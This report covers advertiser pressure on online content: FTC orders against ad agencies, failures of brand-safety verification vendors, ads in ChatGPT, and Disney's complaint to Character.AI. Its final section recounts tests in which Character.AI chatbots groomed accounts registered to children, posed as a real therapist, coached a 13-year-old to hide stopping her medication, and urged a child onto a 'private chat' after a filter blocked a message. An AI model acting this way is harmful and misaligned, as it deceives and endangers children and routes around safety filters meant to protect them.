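The FTC first targeted the agencies through its review of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic. In June 2025 it proposed to allow the deal if Omnicom stopped steering advertising according to publishers' political views, except where a client asked for it. The final order in September extended this to views about the truth of news reporting, as MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* noted. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled immediately. Havas, the last of the six agency groups, later accepted a similar order.

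The FTC could succeed where X had failed partly because only private plaintiffs have to show antitrust injury. It also accused different companies, the advertising agencies, of a different harm. Agencies compete to sell their services to advertisers, and the FTC argues that they would have competed over brand safety too. In 2017 Omnicom had a scorecard that weighed risk against cost for each client. In 2019 Publicis planned a brand safety guide with "a lot more action" than WPP's, and one executive recommended keeping it from the public. The FTC says that a shared minimum standard gave agencies less reason to develop better tools, and that clients reached fewer people as a result.

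This is a reasonable theory, but no court has tested it at trial. Dentsu settled without admitting wrongdoing. Only one commissioner voted on the April case, because the other had stood aside. The complaint alleges that conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in advertising sales as GARM introduced the misinformation category, but gives no figures.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) restricts the agencies' choices when they are made on what it calls "Covered Bases". These are political or ideological viewpoints (including judgements that something is misinformation), journalistic standards set by outsiders, and commitments to diversity. The term excludes fraudulent content.

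| Decision | Position under the Dentsu order |
|---|---|
| An advertiser stops buying space on X because it dislikes the posts there | Allowed |
| An advertiser tells Dentsu to avoid certain political sites | Allowed |
| Dentsu offers that advertiser's list to another client | Forbidden |
| Dentsu, without instructions, keeps clients off sites it considers misinformation | Forbidden |
| Dentsu, without instructions, keeps clients off fraudulent sites | Allowed |
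| Dentsu and another agency agree not to buy space beside a publisher's political commentary | Forbidden |
| Several advertisers agree to leave a platform together | Outside the order, and at issue in X's appeal |

The fourth row goes beyond collusion, since it limits what Dentsu may do on its own. A separate clause bars Dentsu from agreeing with other companies to refuse clients' requests to advertise on a site because of the site's politics. The order applies only in the United States and lasts ten years, with a monitor for the first five. Clients may still request lists on grounds of political ideology, but each year for five years Dentsu must report to the FTC how often publishers appear on them.

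The FTC said the Omnicom order preserved advertisers' freedom to choose where their advertisements appear. Critics with different politics doubt that the order will work well in practice. *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, from the consumer group Public Knowledge, says the order's main purpose was to intimidate agencies and that advertisers may be the biggest losers. *The FTC's DEI for Conservatives*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that Omnicom may be unable to protect its clients' reputations and says the order ignored the FTC's own concerns about prices after the merger.

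Large companies can write their own instructions, but a small one that relied on its agency's general list now has to decide for itself which news sites to avoid, and may not bother.

Many harms from AI systems fall outside these restrictions. An agency may still decide to keep every client away from an app that makes sexual images of real people, as X's chatbot Grok did, because that decision does not depend on anyone's politics. But if an app produces false news stories, the agency needs each client's instruction to avoid it, unless the stories amount to fraud.

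### Pressure on the groups that inform advertisers

X and the FTC have also pursued outside groups that tell advertisers what content their advertisements appear beside. Media Matters, a progressive organisation that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that major brands' advertisements were running next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued Media Matters over the report, and in May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from the organisation as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. A federal judge in Washington blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech.

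NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and sells advertisers lists of sites to avoid. The FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard as well, and in March 2026 it rejected the company's request to withdraw the demand, according to Columbia Gorge News. NewsGuard is also challenging the Omnicom order in court because it stops the world's largest advertising group from using such ratings unless a client asks. NewsGuard's lawyer told appeal judges in October 2026 that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones" (MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026)).

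## How brand-safety verification works and how well it has performed

Besides groups such as NewsGuard, advertisers rely on verification vendors such as Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify, the most widely used. The audience-measurement company Nielsen bought DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion in November 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*). An advertiser can only react to content it knows about, so its influence over websites depends on how well the vendors' software works.

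### From the crawl to the report

A hypothetical bicycle maker wants to advertise on thousands of websites without looking at each one. It writes a policy that rules out, for example, hate speech and graphic violence. Its agency enters the policy into software that bids for advertising space automatically.

The vendor does most of its work before the ad auction. Its software crawls the web and gives each page a category and usually a risk level. Many of the categories come from GARM's standard. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) notes that vendors have to score pages in advance because the auctions close within milliseconds.

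When someone opens a page, the website offers its advertising space for sale and the buying software receives the page's address. The software looks up the address in a stored list of the vendor's scores and declines to bid if the score breaks the bicycle maker's policy. The industry calls this step pre-bid filtering. If the software bids and wins, the advertisement arrives with a tag, a piece of the vendor's code that runs in the reader's browser. The tag can block the advertisement on an unsuitable page or just record where it ran. Afterwards, the vendor reports how many advertisements broke the policy.

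| Step | How an unsuitable page can get through |
|---|---|
| The vendor scores pages | The vendor has never scored this one |
| The buying software looks up the score | The page has changed since the last crawl |
| The tag runs in the browser | The advertiser chose reporting without blocking |
| The vendor writes its report | The vendor misjudged the page and counts it as safe |

The last row matters most to an advertiser trying to judge the service. Suppose the bicycle maker could bid on 10 million spaces, of which 1,000 are on hateful pages, and the vendor recognises 600 of those. The other 400 advertisements run, so the vendor has missed 40% of the hateful placements, but if it uses the same scores for its report, it will find no violations. A report that counted all 400 would still show the campaign as 99.996% safe.

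### Words, pages and whole sites

The crudest filter is a keyword list, which blocks ads from any page containing a word the advertiser has excluded. If the bicycle maker excludes "shot", its ads won't appear beside reports of shootings, but they also won't appear beside a photographer's account of how she shot a wedding.

A site-level score applies to every page of a website. That is reasonable for a recipe magazine with an editor, but much less so for a site where anyone can post. Page-level scores are more exact, but the vendor has to visit each page. Google's buying software usually waits up to 24 hours for IAS to classify a new site, according to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*. DoubleVerify scores a page only after enough ads have appeared on it. Some vendors give an unvisited page its site's score.

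Much of this software reads only text, so it cannot tell what a photograph or video shows. Apps are even harder to classify, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that some vendors rely on their app store descriptions. On social media, vendors need the platform to let them measure posts directly or to supply the data. Google's buying software does not offer IAS's pre-bid check for YouTube, only a report after the campaign.

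### Advertisements beside slurs, 2024

In 2024 the head of media at a multinational company asked Adalytics, a research firm, to review where the company's advertisements were running. The company's agency, buying-software provider and verification vendor had all described its campaigns as 100% brand safe. Adalytics found the advertisements on pages with obscene titles, and then looked at other companies' advertisements.

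For Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology*, marketers from several large companies picked out pages they considered unsuitable. The several dozen pages listed are all on Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopaedias, although Adalytics saw similar cases on other sites. The researchers then recorded which advertisements appeared on these pages and read their code. For some advertisements, the code included the names of the brand-safety services the advertiser was apparently paying for.

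Advertisements for IKEA, Disney and UPS appeared on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, and the advertisements' code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's brand-safety product. Grammarly apparently paid for IAS's product, but its advertisement still appeared on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. Adalytics also captured scores from IAS's server, which rated a page with a racial slur as its title "very low" risk in all seven categories. The title was in decorative letters, which may have kept the software from recognising the slur, but another page with a slur in ordinary letters got the same scores.

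These findings show that the software can fail badly, but not how often. Adalytics used whatever examples it could easily obtain and did not estimate how common they were. Some of the pages were entries on subjects such as war crimes, and an advertiser might accept having its ads on them. Some companies may also have chosen lax settings, and a vendor may have cancelled charges afterwards, which Adalytics could not have seen.

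Lax settings cannot explain why IAS's server returned "very low" for a page titled with a slur. The scores came from a tool that IAS supplies to website owners, so advertisers may have received different ones. Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors did not report individual pages, which left them little chance of finding out. They could learn how many of their advertisements had run on a site, but not whether one had run on the page about lynching.

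### An image-hosting site, 2025

Adalytics found its next case by accident, while studying how American government advertisements reached bots (automated visitors). Some archived pages from the image-hosting site imgBB showed advertisements for major brands beside sexual images of children. Anyone can upload pictures to the site without registering. Mishra reports in the trade magazine Campaign Asia that users could hide their pages from search engines and set them to self-delete, and that the archived material dated from 2021 to 2023.

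Adalytics alerted the FBI and child-protection organisations before it published *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* on 7 February 2025. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined some of the images and believed they met the Canadian legal definition of child sexual abuse material. At least 80 companies had advertised on the site, according to Mediaweek's *How shocking Adalytics investigation reinforces Kargo's commitment to transparency* (2025). That figure covers the whole site, most of which may have been harmless, so not all of these companies' advertisements necessarily appeared beside abuse.

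DoubleVerify replied the same day in its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025). It said imgBB accounted for 0.000047% of all the advertising it had measured in the previous 30 days. At that rate, an average campaign of 100 million advertisements would include 47 on imgBB. DoubleVerify added that its software had blocked tens of thousands more, that most of the advertisements that ran had appeared beside neutral pictures, and that nothing in Adalytics's report explicitly showed a client's advertisement beside child abuse.

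It also objected to how Adalytics read its tags. A client may have bought measurement without blocking or chosen settings that allowed the page, so a tag on a bad page does not prove that blocking failed. The objection is fair and also weakens part of the 2024 report.

The low percentage offers only limited reassurance. Some advertisers told Adalytics that they would not tolerate even one advertisement beside the worst material. DoubleVerify also scores only pages with enough advertising traffic, so it is likely to miss pages that a few people share privately. A page set to be deleted after a day may be gone before any vendor scores it. Clients can choose to avoid all unscored pages, and DoubleVerify said that most users of its pre-bid product did so.

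A vendor could have kept advertisements off imgBB without examining the site's images. According to Adalytics, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, had sent the site dozens of notices in recent years. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked DoubleVerify whether it checked the center's yearly reports and, if so, why it had continued to allow advertisements on imgBB. They also asked how many pages DoubleVerify had reported to the center since 2021.

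The senators also sent letters to IAS, Google, Amazon and two bodies that certify vendors, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. In the letter to IAS, which Senator Blackburn's office also released, they worried that advertisers relied on the company "without knowing exactly where those ads are shown".

DoubleVerify blocked imgBB and related sites for its clients while it investigated, and promised stricter standards for other image hosts. It also agreed to give advertisers page-level reports, as Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy* notes. IAS has arranged to use detection lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, in its products. These lists could help with pages that get too little traffic for an ordinary score.

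These measures cut off the sites' advertising income but did not remove the images, some of which had already come down on the orders of American and Canadian authorities. Experts interviewed for The Media Leader's *How can brands avoid advertising against CSAM?* recommended that advertisers buy space only on a list of approved sites and rely less on verification software. A careful list would have excluded imgBB, though it would also exclude good small sites that nobody had yet approved.

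### When the software mistrusts the news

The same software can also keep advertisements away from ordinary journalism. Adalytics collected these scores from IAS's server, and inferred the categories from abbreviations in the code:

| Page | Category | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| CNN article about a new space capsule | Adult content | High |
| Reuters article about an antitrust suit against Apple | Hate speech | Medium |
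| Washington Post article about workplace injuries | Violence | Medium |
| Lifestyle article about pumpkin spice lattes | Alcohol | Medium |
| Fandom page with a racial slur as its title | All seven | Very low |

The front page of the Washington Post received a "medium" score for violence at least once in ten of the twelve months from April 2023 to March 2024. That score may be accurate, since front pages often report wars and murders. But an advertiser that excludes everything above low risk would block one of the country's main newspapers along with the violent material it meant to avoid.

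How much income newspapers lose this way depends on the advertisers' settings. Google describes IAS's moderate-risk pages as generally acceptable to most brands and its high-risk pages as probably unusable for leading ones. By that description, many companies would still have bought space on the Post's front page, but the article about the space capsule would have lost its best-paying advertisers. The scores alone do not show how many advertisements either page lost.

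Vendors have a reason to be too strict with news. If an advertisement runs beside a slur, somebody may take a screenshot and the client will complain. If the software wrongly blocks a newspaper, the client buys space somewhere else and probably never notices. The newspaper, which is not the vendor's client, loses the income.

### Who pays the vendor and who checks its work

DoubleVerify charges advertisers for each thousand advertisements it measures, so it earns the same for a wrong score as for a right one unless clients find the mistake and leave. Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, reports total revenue of $205.6 million for the third quarter of 2026.

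Vendors also sell services to the websites they score. DoubleVerify earned $45.5 million from that side of the market in 2023, and IAS earned $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024. Fandom named both as partners in its material for advertisers, so scoring its pages more harshly would reduce a partner's advertising income. Adalytics did not claim that these relationships affected any score, and advertisers probably supply most of DoubleVerify's revenue, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied. But advertisers who can't see page-level results can't rule out an effect on scores.

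The Media Rating Council, an American non-profit, audits vendors that volunteer. In October 2025 it acknowledged that its accreditation had caused confusion. It had audited many vendors only on how they classify sites from text, but those vendors often sold the service as "brand safety". *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) gave them six months to drop the term unless they could also analyse images, video and audio. Vendors that check only text may still call the service "suitability", but they must now tell clients what they leave out, how often they crawl and how large their errors are.

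The council published its stricter standard in 2018, but few vendors tried to meet it. In January 2026, according to Digiday, Zefr became the first outside vendor to succeed. Its accreditation covers English-language videos on YouTube. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Updates* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include Shorts, the platform's short clips. In a DoubleVerify press release (2026) that April, the council's head confirmed that DoubleVerify had kept its accreditation for the text-based service.

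The council's brand-safety audits are voluntary. Meta withdrew Facebook and Instagram from them only months after gaining accreditation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an advertising industry body that also certifies vendors for brand safety, had already certified DoubleVerify and IAS when Adalytics found their clients' advertisements beside slurs.

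Outside researchers can check without permission, but they risk a lawsuit. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over a different report, from March 2025, which suggested that advertisers had paid for ads shown to bots. DoubleVerify says it removes such views from the bill afterwards and that Adalytics left this out. The Media Rating Council made a similar criticism.

On 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics proceed, including claims of false advertising and defamation. The judge had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Adalytics's report was wrong. Adalytics sells a competing service, and MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* explains that DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the report to promote its own business.

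Adalytics had warned readers not to infer that any vendor was at fault. Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, notes that the judge found this warning insufficient because it did not disclaim the specific implication in dispute. Adalytics' commercial motive is a good reason to read its reports carefully, but the suit raises C, the cost of acting, for the next researcher who wants to test a vendor's scores.

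### Avoiding pages written by AI

Vendors now also sell tools for avoiding "AI slop", mass-produced pages that software has written with little human input. DoubleVerify's AI SlopStopper filters out such pages before advertisers bid and measures them afterwards (DoubleVerify, 2025).

In July 2026, TAG and the Association of National Advertisers published an estimate of how much advertising money these pages receive (TAG, 2026). They applied two methods to the same set of advertising data. When they classified whole sites, covering $34 million of spending, slop accounted for 2.4% of the total. When they examined individual pages as a reader would see them, and had people check the flagged pages, the share was 1.3%. An advertiser spending $1 million on the open web would therefore pay about $13,000 to $24,000 for slop, though the share for individual advertisers ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%.

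Older quality checks graded slop as premium more than 70% of the time, because it had fewer bots among its visitors than other pages and its advertisements were slightly more visible. Advertisers also paid more for it, $7.08 per thousand views against $6.15. Near-identical templates were a better warning sign, and the researchers found them on 30% of slop sites and 1.2% of the others.

If the tools work, a website owner who fills pages with invented recipes loses advertising income, but the company whose model wrote them loses nothing directly, because the owner's advertisers are not its customers. Nobody corrects the model, which will write the same recipe for the next person who asks. At most, the tools make slop less profitable, so that website owners order less of it.

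They also look for low quality, which is different from danger. They might pass a page of confident, well-written but harmful medical advice and would reject a dull but harmless page about hairstyles. Ten months after Disney complained that some Character.AI chatbots were dangerous to children, TAG gave Character.AI as an example of a high-quality AI product that did not count as slop.

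## Advertising in ChatGPT and other AI chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. It asked the first brands to spend at least $200,000, according to an Adweek report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the next countries. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system to small businesses, and by the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and offered advertising in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

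Ads in ChatGPT appear below an answer, in a box that OpenAI labels as advertising. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Advertisers set a maximum bid and can supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's software chooses an ad based on the bids, the hints and the current conversation, and may also use past chats if the user allows personalisation. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the hints do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

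### Which conversations carry advertising

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, lists two kinds of conversation that should carry no ads. "Brand-unsafe contexts" include hate speech, graphic violence, misinformation and political campaigning, which are similar to the categories vendors use for websites. "Sensitive user contexts" include grief, serious illness, financial hardship and "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT".

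Advertisers might not have asked for the list of sensitive contexts. A diet company, for example, might see someone in distress about their weight as a likely customer. Unlike ordinary brand safety rules, which keep ads away from content that could hurt the advertiser, the list protects users from advertisers.

OpenAI says its software considers whether a subject is central to the conversation, so a passing mention may not matter. The conversations in this table are invented, and the right-hand column applies the published rules to them:

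| Conversation | Can it carry an ad? |
|---|---|
| A user compares running shoes | Yes |
| A user planning a holiday mentions a past war in passing | Probably |
| A user asks in general terms how people treat a sore knee | Possibly, since April 2026 |
| A novelist asks for a graphic torture scene | Probably not, even though it is fiction |
| A user describes their own cancer diagnosis | No |
| A user says that ChatGPT has replaced all their friends | No |

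The entry for the sore knee reflects a change that OpenAI made two months after the launch. OpenAI had kept ads out of medical, legal and financial advice by default, but now blocks them there only if the conversation is sensitive or breaks another rule. Search Engine Journal reports that a later test by SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature. Google may be more careful about health, or it may show fewer ads in AI Mode on every subject.

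OpenAI shows no ads to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. It also shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, using the age on the account and a prediction based on how the person uses ChatGPT. Logged-out users have no account to check, and OpenAI says only that the ads they see are appropriate for all audiences.

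OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads do not influence answers. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and by default ChatGPT cannot see which ad a user has been shown. An advertiser therefore has no obvious way to buy a favourable answer. But the promise covers only the influence of the ads themselves, and does not stop OpenAI from considering its advertising income when deciding how its next model should behave. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot check for such changes because they have no access to the training data or methods.

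### Why a web-page checker cannot check a chat

On the web, a vendor's software visits a page in advance and stores a score under the page's address. This does not work for a private conversation, because it has no public address and its text does not exist until the user writes a message and ChatGPT answers it. Two people who ask the same question may also get different answers, so a score for one conversation is of little use for judging the other.

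A conversation's subject can also change after the ad has appeared. Suppose a user asks about running shoes and gets an ad from a shoe company. Three messages later, she says she runs for four hours a day and has almost stopped eating. The placement was reasonable when OpenAI's software made it, but a screenshot would show the shoe company's ad above an account of an eating disorder.

Only the user is likely to take a screenshot of an ad in their chat, and a reporter who wants to see the ad needs that user's help. The chance that the public connects a harm to a brand, p, is therefore low for most conversations.

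OpenAI gives advertisers total views, clicks, spending and resulting purchases or sign-ups, but does not show them the conversations in which their ads appear. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* notes that every decision about where an ad appears goes through OpenAI's system. An OpenAI executive told aiadeconomy, in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, that the company matches ads to conversations itself because it does not share the conversations with advertisers. This gives users a good reason to trust ChatGPT with private matters, but it also means advertisers have to rely on the company that sells them the space.

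### What could replace the page score

Of the systems that could check where ads appear, only OpenAI's own software already has the whole conversation. Using it doesn't expose the conversation to outsiders, although users may dislike having their messages analysed for advertising at all. But OpenAI earns money when the software allows an ad, and it concedes in its policies that "no review system is perfect" without giving an error rate. NYU Stern doubts that a language model can reliably recognise a sensitive subject among billions of personal questions.

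Aggregate reports disclose little about individual users, but advertisers can learn almost nothing about safety from them. A bicycle maker that learns a million people saw its ad and 8,000 clicked still cannot tell whether a hundred of those people were discussing suicide. OpenAI could make the reports more useful by adding the number of ads it later judged misplaced, but advertisers would have to trust its count.

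Test prompts, like those SE Ranking used, don't expose any real user. They can show how a rule works in ordinary cases, but they are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose OpenAI's software wrongly allows an ad in one of every 10,000 sensitive conversations. A researcher who tries 1,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. But if users have ten million sensitive conversations a week, about 1,000 of those conversations will carry ads. A researcher would also struggle to imitate someone who has confided in ChatGPT for months, which matters because past chats can affect which ad appears.

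An outside vendor could find more, depending on what OpenAI lets it see. On 5 October 2026 IAS announced that it was reporting on ads in ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers. IAS did not explain its method, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*. It might receive data from OpenAI, run its own code or examine a sample, and these would provide very different levels of assurance. If OpenAI sends only a category for each conversation, IAS can count the categories but can't check whether they are right.

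| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Privacy cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own classification | The subject of each conversation | OpenAI profits from the ads it allows | No outsider sees the chat, but software analyses it |
| Aggregate reports | Views, clicks and spending | No information about the conversations | Low |
| Test prompts | Ads beside invented conversations | Likely to miss rare failures | None for real users |
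| Vendor that receives categories | How many ads ran beside each category | Cannot detect a wrong category | Low |
| Vendor that reads conversations | Wrong categories and misplaced ads | Needs the access that OpenAI has promised not to give advertisers | High |

As a compromise, OpenAI could run the vendor's software inside its own systems and share only the totals. Nobody outside OpenAI would read a message, and the vendor could still estimate how often OpenAI's software was wrong. The vendor would have to choose the sample, since OpenAI could otherwise provide only easy conversations.

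Outside companies already have some access for a different purpose. Digiday's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads get its first conversion API partner in LiveRamp* describes how the data company LiveRamp connects ads in ChatGPT with later purchases, including those in shops. The method uses personal information to measure sales and does not show the advertiser whether the conversation was suitable.

Verification vendors have a commercial interest in chatbot advertising. IAS's warning that brands would face a "blind spot" without independent verification is plausible, but IAS sells that verification. DoubleVerify is developing a pilot with OpenAI to check where ads appear. It has also published a result favourable to ChatGPT, in which Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer there than its average for paid search. OpenAI repeated the figure in its own announcement, according to *OpenAI Launches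 Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Helping to promote ChatGPT puts DoubleVerify in an awkward position if it has to report that OpenAI placed ads badly. Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, asks whether the pilot's first results will come with disclosed methods.

Still, OpenAI accepted some outside checking within eight months of the launch. Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement* says that marketing chiefs usually have to fight for years to get this concession from an advertising platform. It also quotes an analyst, Claire Holubowskyj, who argues that OpenAI needs outside verification because it refuses to share chats. Advertisers evidently have enough leverage to change how OpenAI reports on ads, but they would need more to change how ChatGPT behaves.

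### What an advertiser's departure would cost OpenAI

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Mills (2026) gave the same figure in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season, or 4% of the total. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, which would be 6%, but that figure extrapolates from one of the year's busiest shopping days. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the pace will last.

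OpenAI does not publish what individual advertisers spend. A very large advertiser that spent $20 million a year would supply 1% of ChatGPT's advertising income. If it left and nobody replaced it, OpenAI would lose 0.04% of its total revenue. At Facebook in 2020, the 100 biggest advertisers supplied about 6% of advertising income. If the share were the same at ChatGPT, a one-month boycott by its 100 biggest advertisers would cost OpenAI $10 million. Their share may well be higher, because OpenAI's advertising business is new and began with large brands. Even if they supplied half, the boycott would cost about $83 million, or 2% of OpenAI's revenue for that month.

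OpenAI sells ad space in ChatGPT by auction, as Facebook does, so if some advertisers withdrew, other bidders would replace part of the lost revenue. They would replace less of it if few companies wanted the space, which is more likely in a young market than on Facebook.

Suppose a group of advertisers wants ChatGPT to cut short conversations that show signs of emotional dependence, but OpenAI expects this to drive away subscribers who pay it a total of $500 million a year. If each advertiser spends $20 million a year, at least 25 would have to threaten to leave to match that loss, and all of them would have to stay away for as long as the subscribers did. In the United States, they would also have to consider the antitrust questions in X's lawsuit.

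These sums may understate advertisers' leverage, because OpenAI also cares about future income. Its advertising revenue doubled from an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion in November, while its total revenue hardly changed between late September and late November. OpenAI also wants to sell shares to the public and will need to convince investors that it will grow. AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, apparently from advertising alone. If that happened, advertisers would matter far more than they do now. Even today, a public walkout by advertisers could hurt OpenAI if it made investors doubt the forecast.

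Advertisers that get few customers from ChatGPT would also lose little by leaving, so C, their cost of acting, is low. In August, agencies complained on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT ads were performing poorly, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The British government put pressure on YouTube by withdrawing its ads, but governments cannot do this to OpenAI because it does not accept their advertising.

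### Whether advertising makes a chatbot more cautious

Pressure from advertisers could plausibly change how ChatGPT responds to users as well as where ads appear. OpenAI needs software that recognises self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence so that it can keep ads out of those conversations. It could use the same signals to offer help or give a more careful answer with little extra work. Advertisers may also dislike being associated with a chatbot that has a bad reputation, even if their own ads appear only beside recipes. In 2019, YouTube closed comments on videos of children, although it could have just moved the ads.

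The caution might extend to subjects where users need a frank answer. OpenAI earns nothing from ads in a conversation about a war or a contested social issue, so it would gain if ChatGPT steered people towards shopping. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers is meant to rule this out, but outsiders would struggle to detect a slight change.

Withholding ads is much cheaper than changing the chatbot, though. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so advertising worth $2 billion a year comes to about $1.67 per user. The figure is higher for people who see ads, since many users see none. Even so, OpenAI could probably remove every ad from a deeply dependent user's conversations and lose only a few dollars a year. Advertisers would then have nothing to complain about, even if the user kept talking to ChatGPT for six hours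 a day.

Advertising could even make that habit profitable. A user on a flat subscription costs the developer more with every message, while a free user who sees ads may bring in more revenue. OpenAI openly gives free users more messages in return for seeing ads. A user who talks to ChatGPT all day about loneliness should see no ads in those conversations, but may also ask it about shoes, holidays and kitchen equipment, where ads can appear, so OpenAI can still profit from the user's dependence.

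OpenAI says, "We don't optimize for time spent." Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, has said that ads should be judged by whether they help people get things done. OpenAI's way of selling ads gives these statements some support, because in most campaigns advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for outcomes such as purchases. Under those terms, an extra hour of conversation that produces no clicks is worth little to OpenAI. Longer conversations could still raise its income, though, by giving users more chances to click and the software more information for choosing ads. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI rewards when it trains its models and what it measures when it tests changes to ChatGPT, but the reports that advertisers receive include neither.

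Pressure on the separation between ads and answers may also grow. NYU Stern doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labelled ad box when people value ChatGPT for its answers. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. That could mean something harmless, such as a shop assistant the user chooses to talk to, but it would bring advertisers closer to the conversation.

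A bad answer can harm children and subscribers on the ad-free plans as easily as anyone else. If OpenAI's age checks work, a 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT for a dangerous diet sees no ads, so no advertiser's name appears in the conversation and no advertiser has a placement there to withdraw.

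## Disney and Character.AI

A character's owner may have a stake in a child's conversation with a chatbot that uses the character's name, even when the conversation carries no advertising. Disney was in this position in September 2025, when two American child-safety groups published their test results for Character.AI.

### Tests on accounts registered to children

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), produced with the campaign group Heat Initiative, describes how adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. The platform's minimum age was 13, so they registered the 12-year-old as 13 and told the chatbots she was 12. The researchers picked ten chatbots to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each one for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They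 then dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the remaining 26.

In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful responses, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Kind of harm | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old "art teacher" confesses romantic feelings to a 12-year-old pupil |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | A "therapist" insists that it is a real person with years of training |
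| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Zoro, a pirate from the series One Piece, suggests faking a kidnapping to deceive a girl's parents |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Rey from Star Wars tells a 13-year-old how to hide that she has stopped taking antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A chatbot based on an internet personality helps plan the humiliation of a transgender pupil |

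The total is a poor guide to what an ordinary child would encounter, because the researchers chose the chatbots, dropped the dull ones, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see how the chatbots would respond. They also put excessive praise and face-stroking in the same category as sexual role-play. But the worst examples are alarming even if they are rare, because no chatbot should coach a girl who has just said she is 13 to deceive her parents about her medication.

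Character.AI already had guardrails on children's accounts, which stopped several sexual scenes but were crude. When a filter blocked a message from a 21-year-old "artist" to the 12-year-old, the chatbot urged her to move to a "private chat". In another conversation, the therapist asked a girl her age, and the filter stopped her from typing 13.

### Disney's letter

Disney cited these tests when it wrote to Character.AI later that month. It complained that the platform had copied and made money from its characters without permission, including some from Pixar, Star Wars and Marvel films. It also said that some of the copies endangered children, which it called "anathema to the very essence of the Disney brand".

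Disney had no right to sue on the children's behalf, so its complaint about harm to them mainly served to show how much the copying could damage Disney. Judging by the list of names in the appendix, about 15 of the 50 chatbots in the tests played characters that Disney owns. Anyone who read about the results could easily connect them with Disney, so the tests raised the risk to its reputation, while a lawyer's letter cost no more than before.

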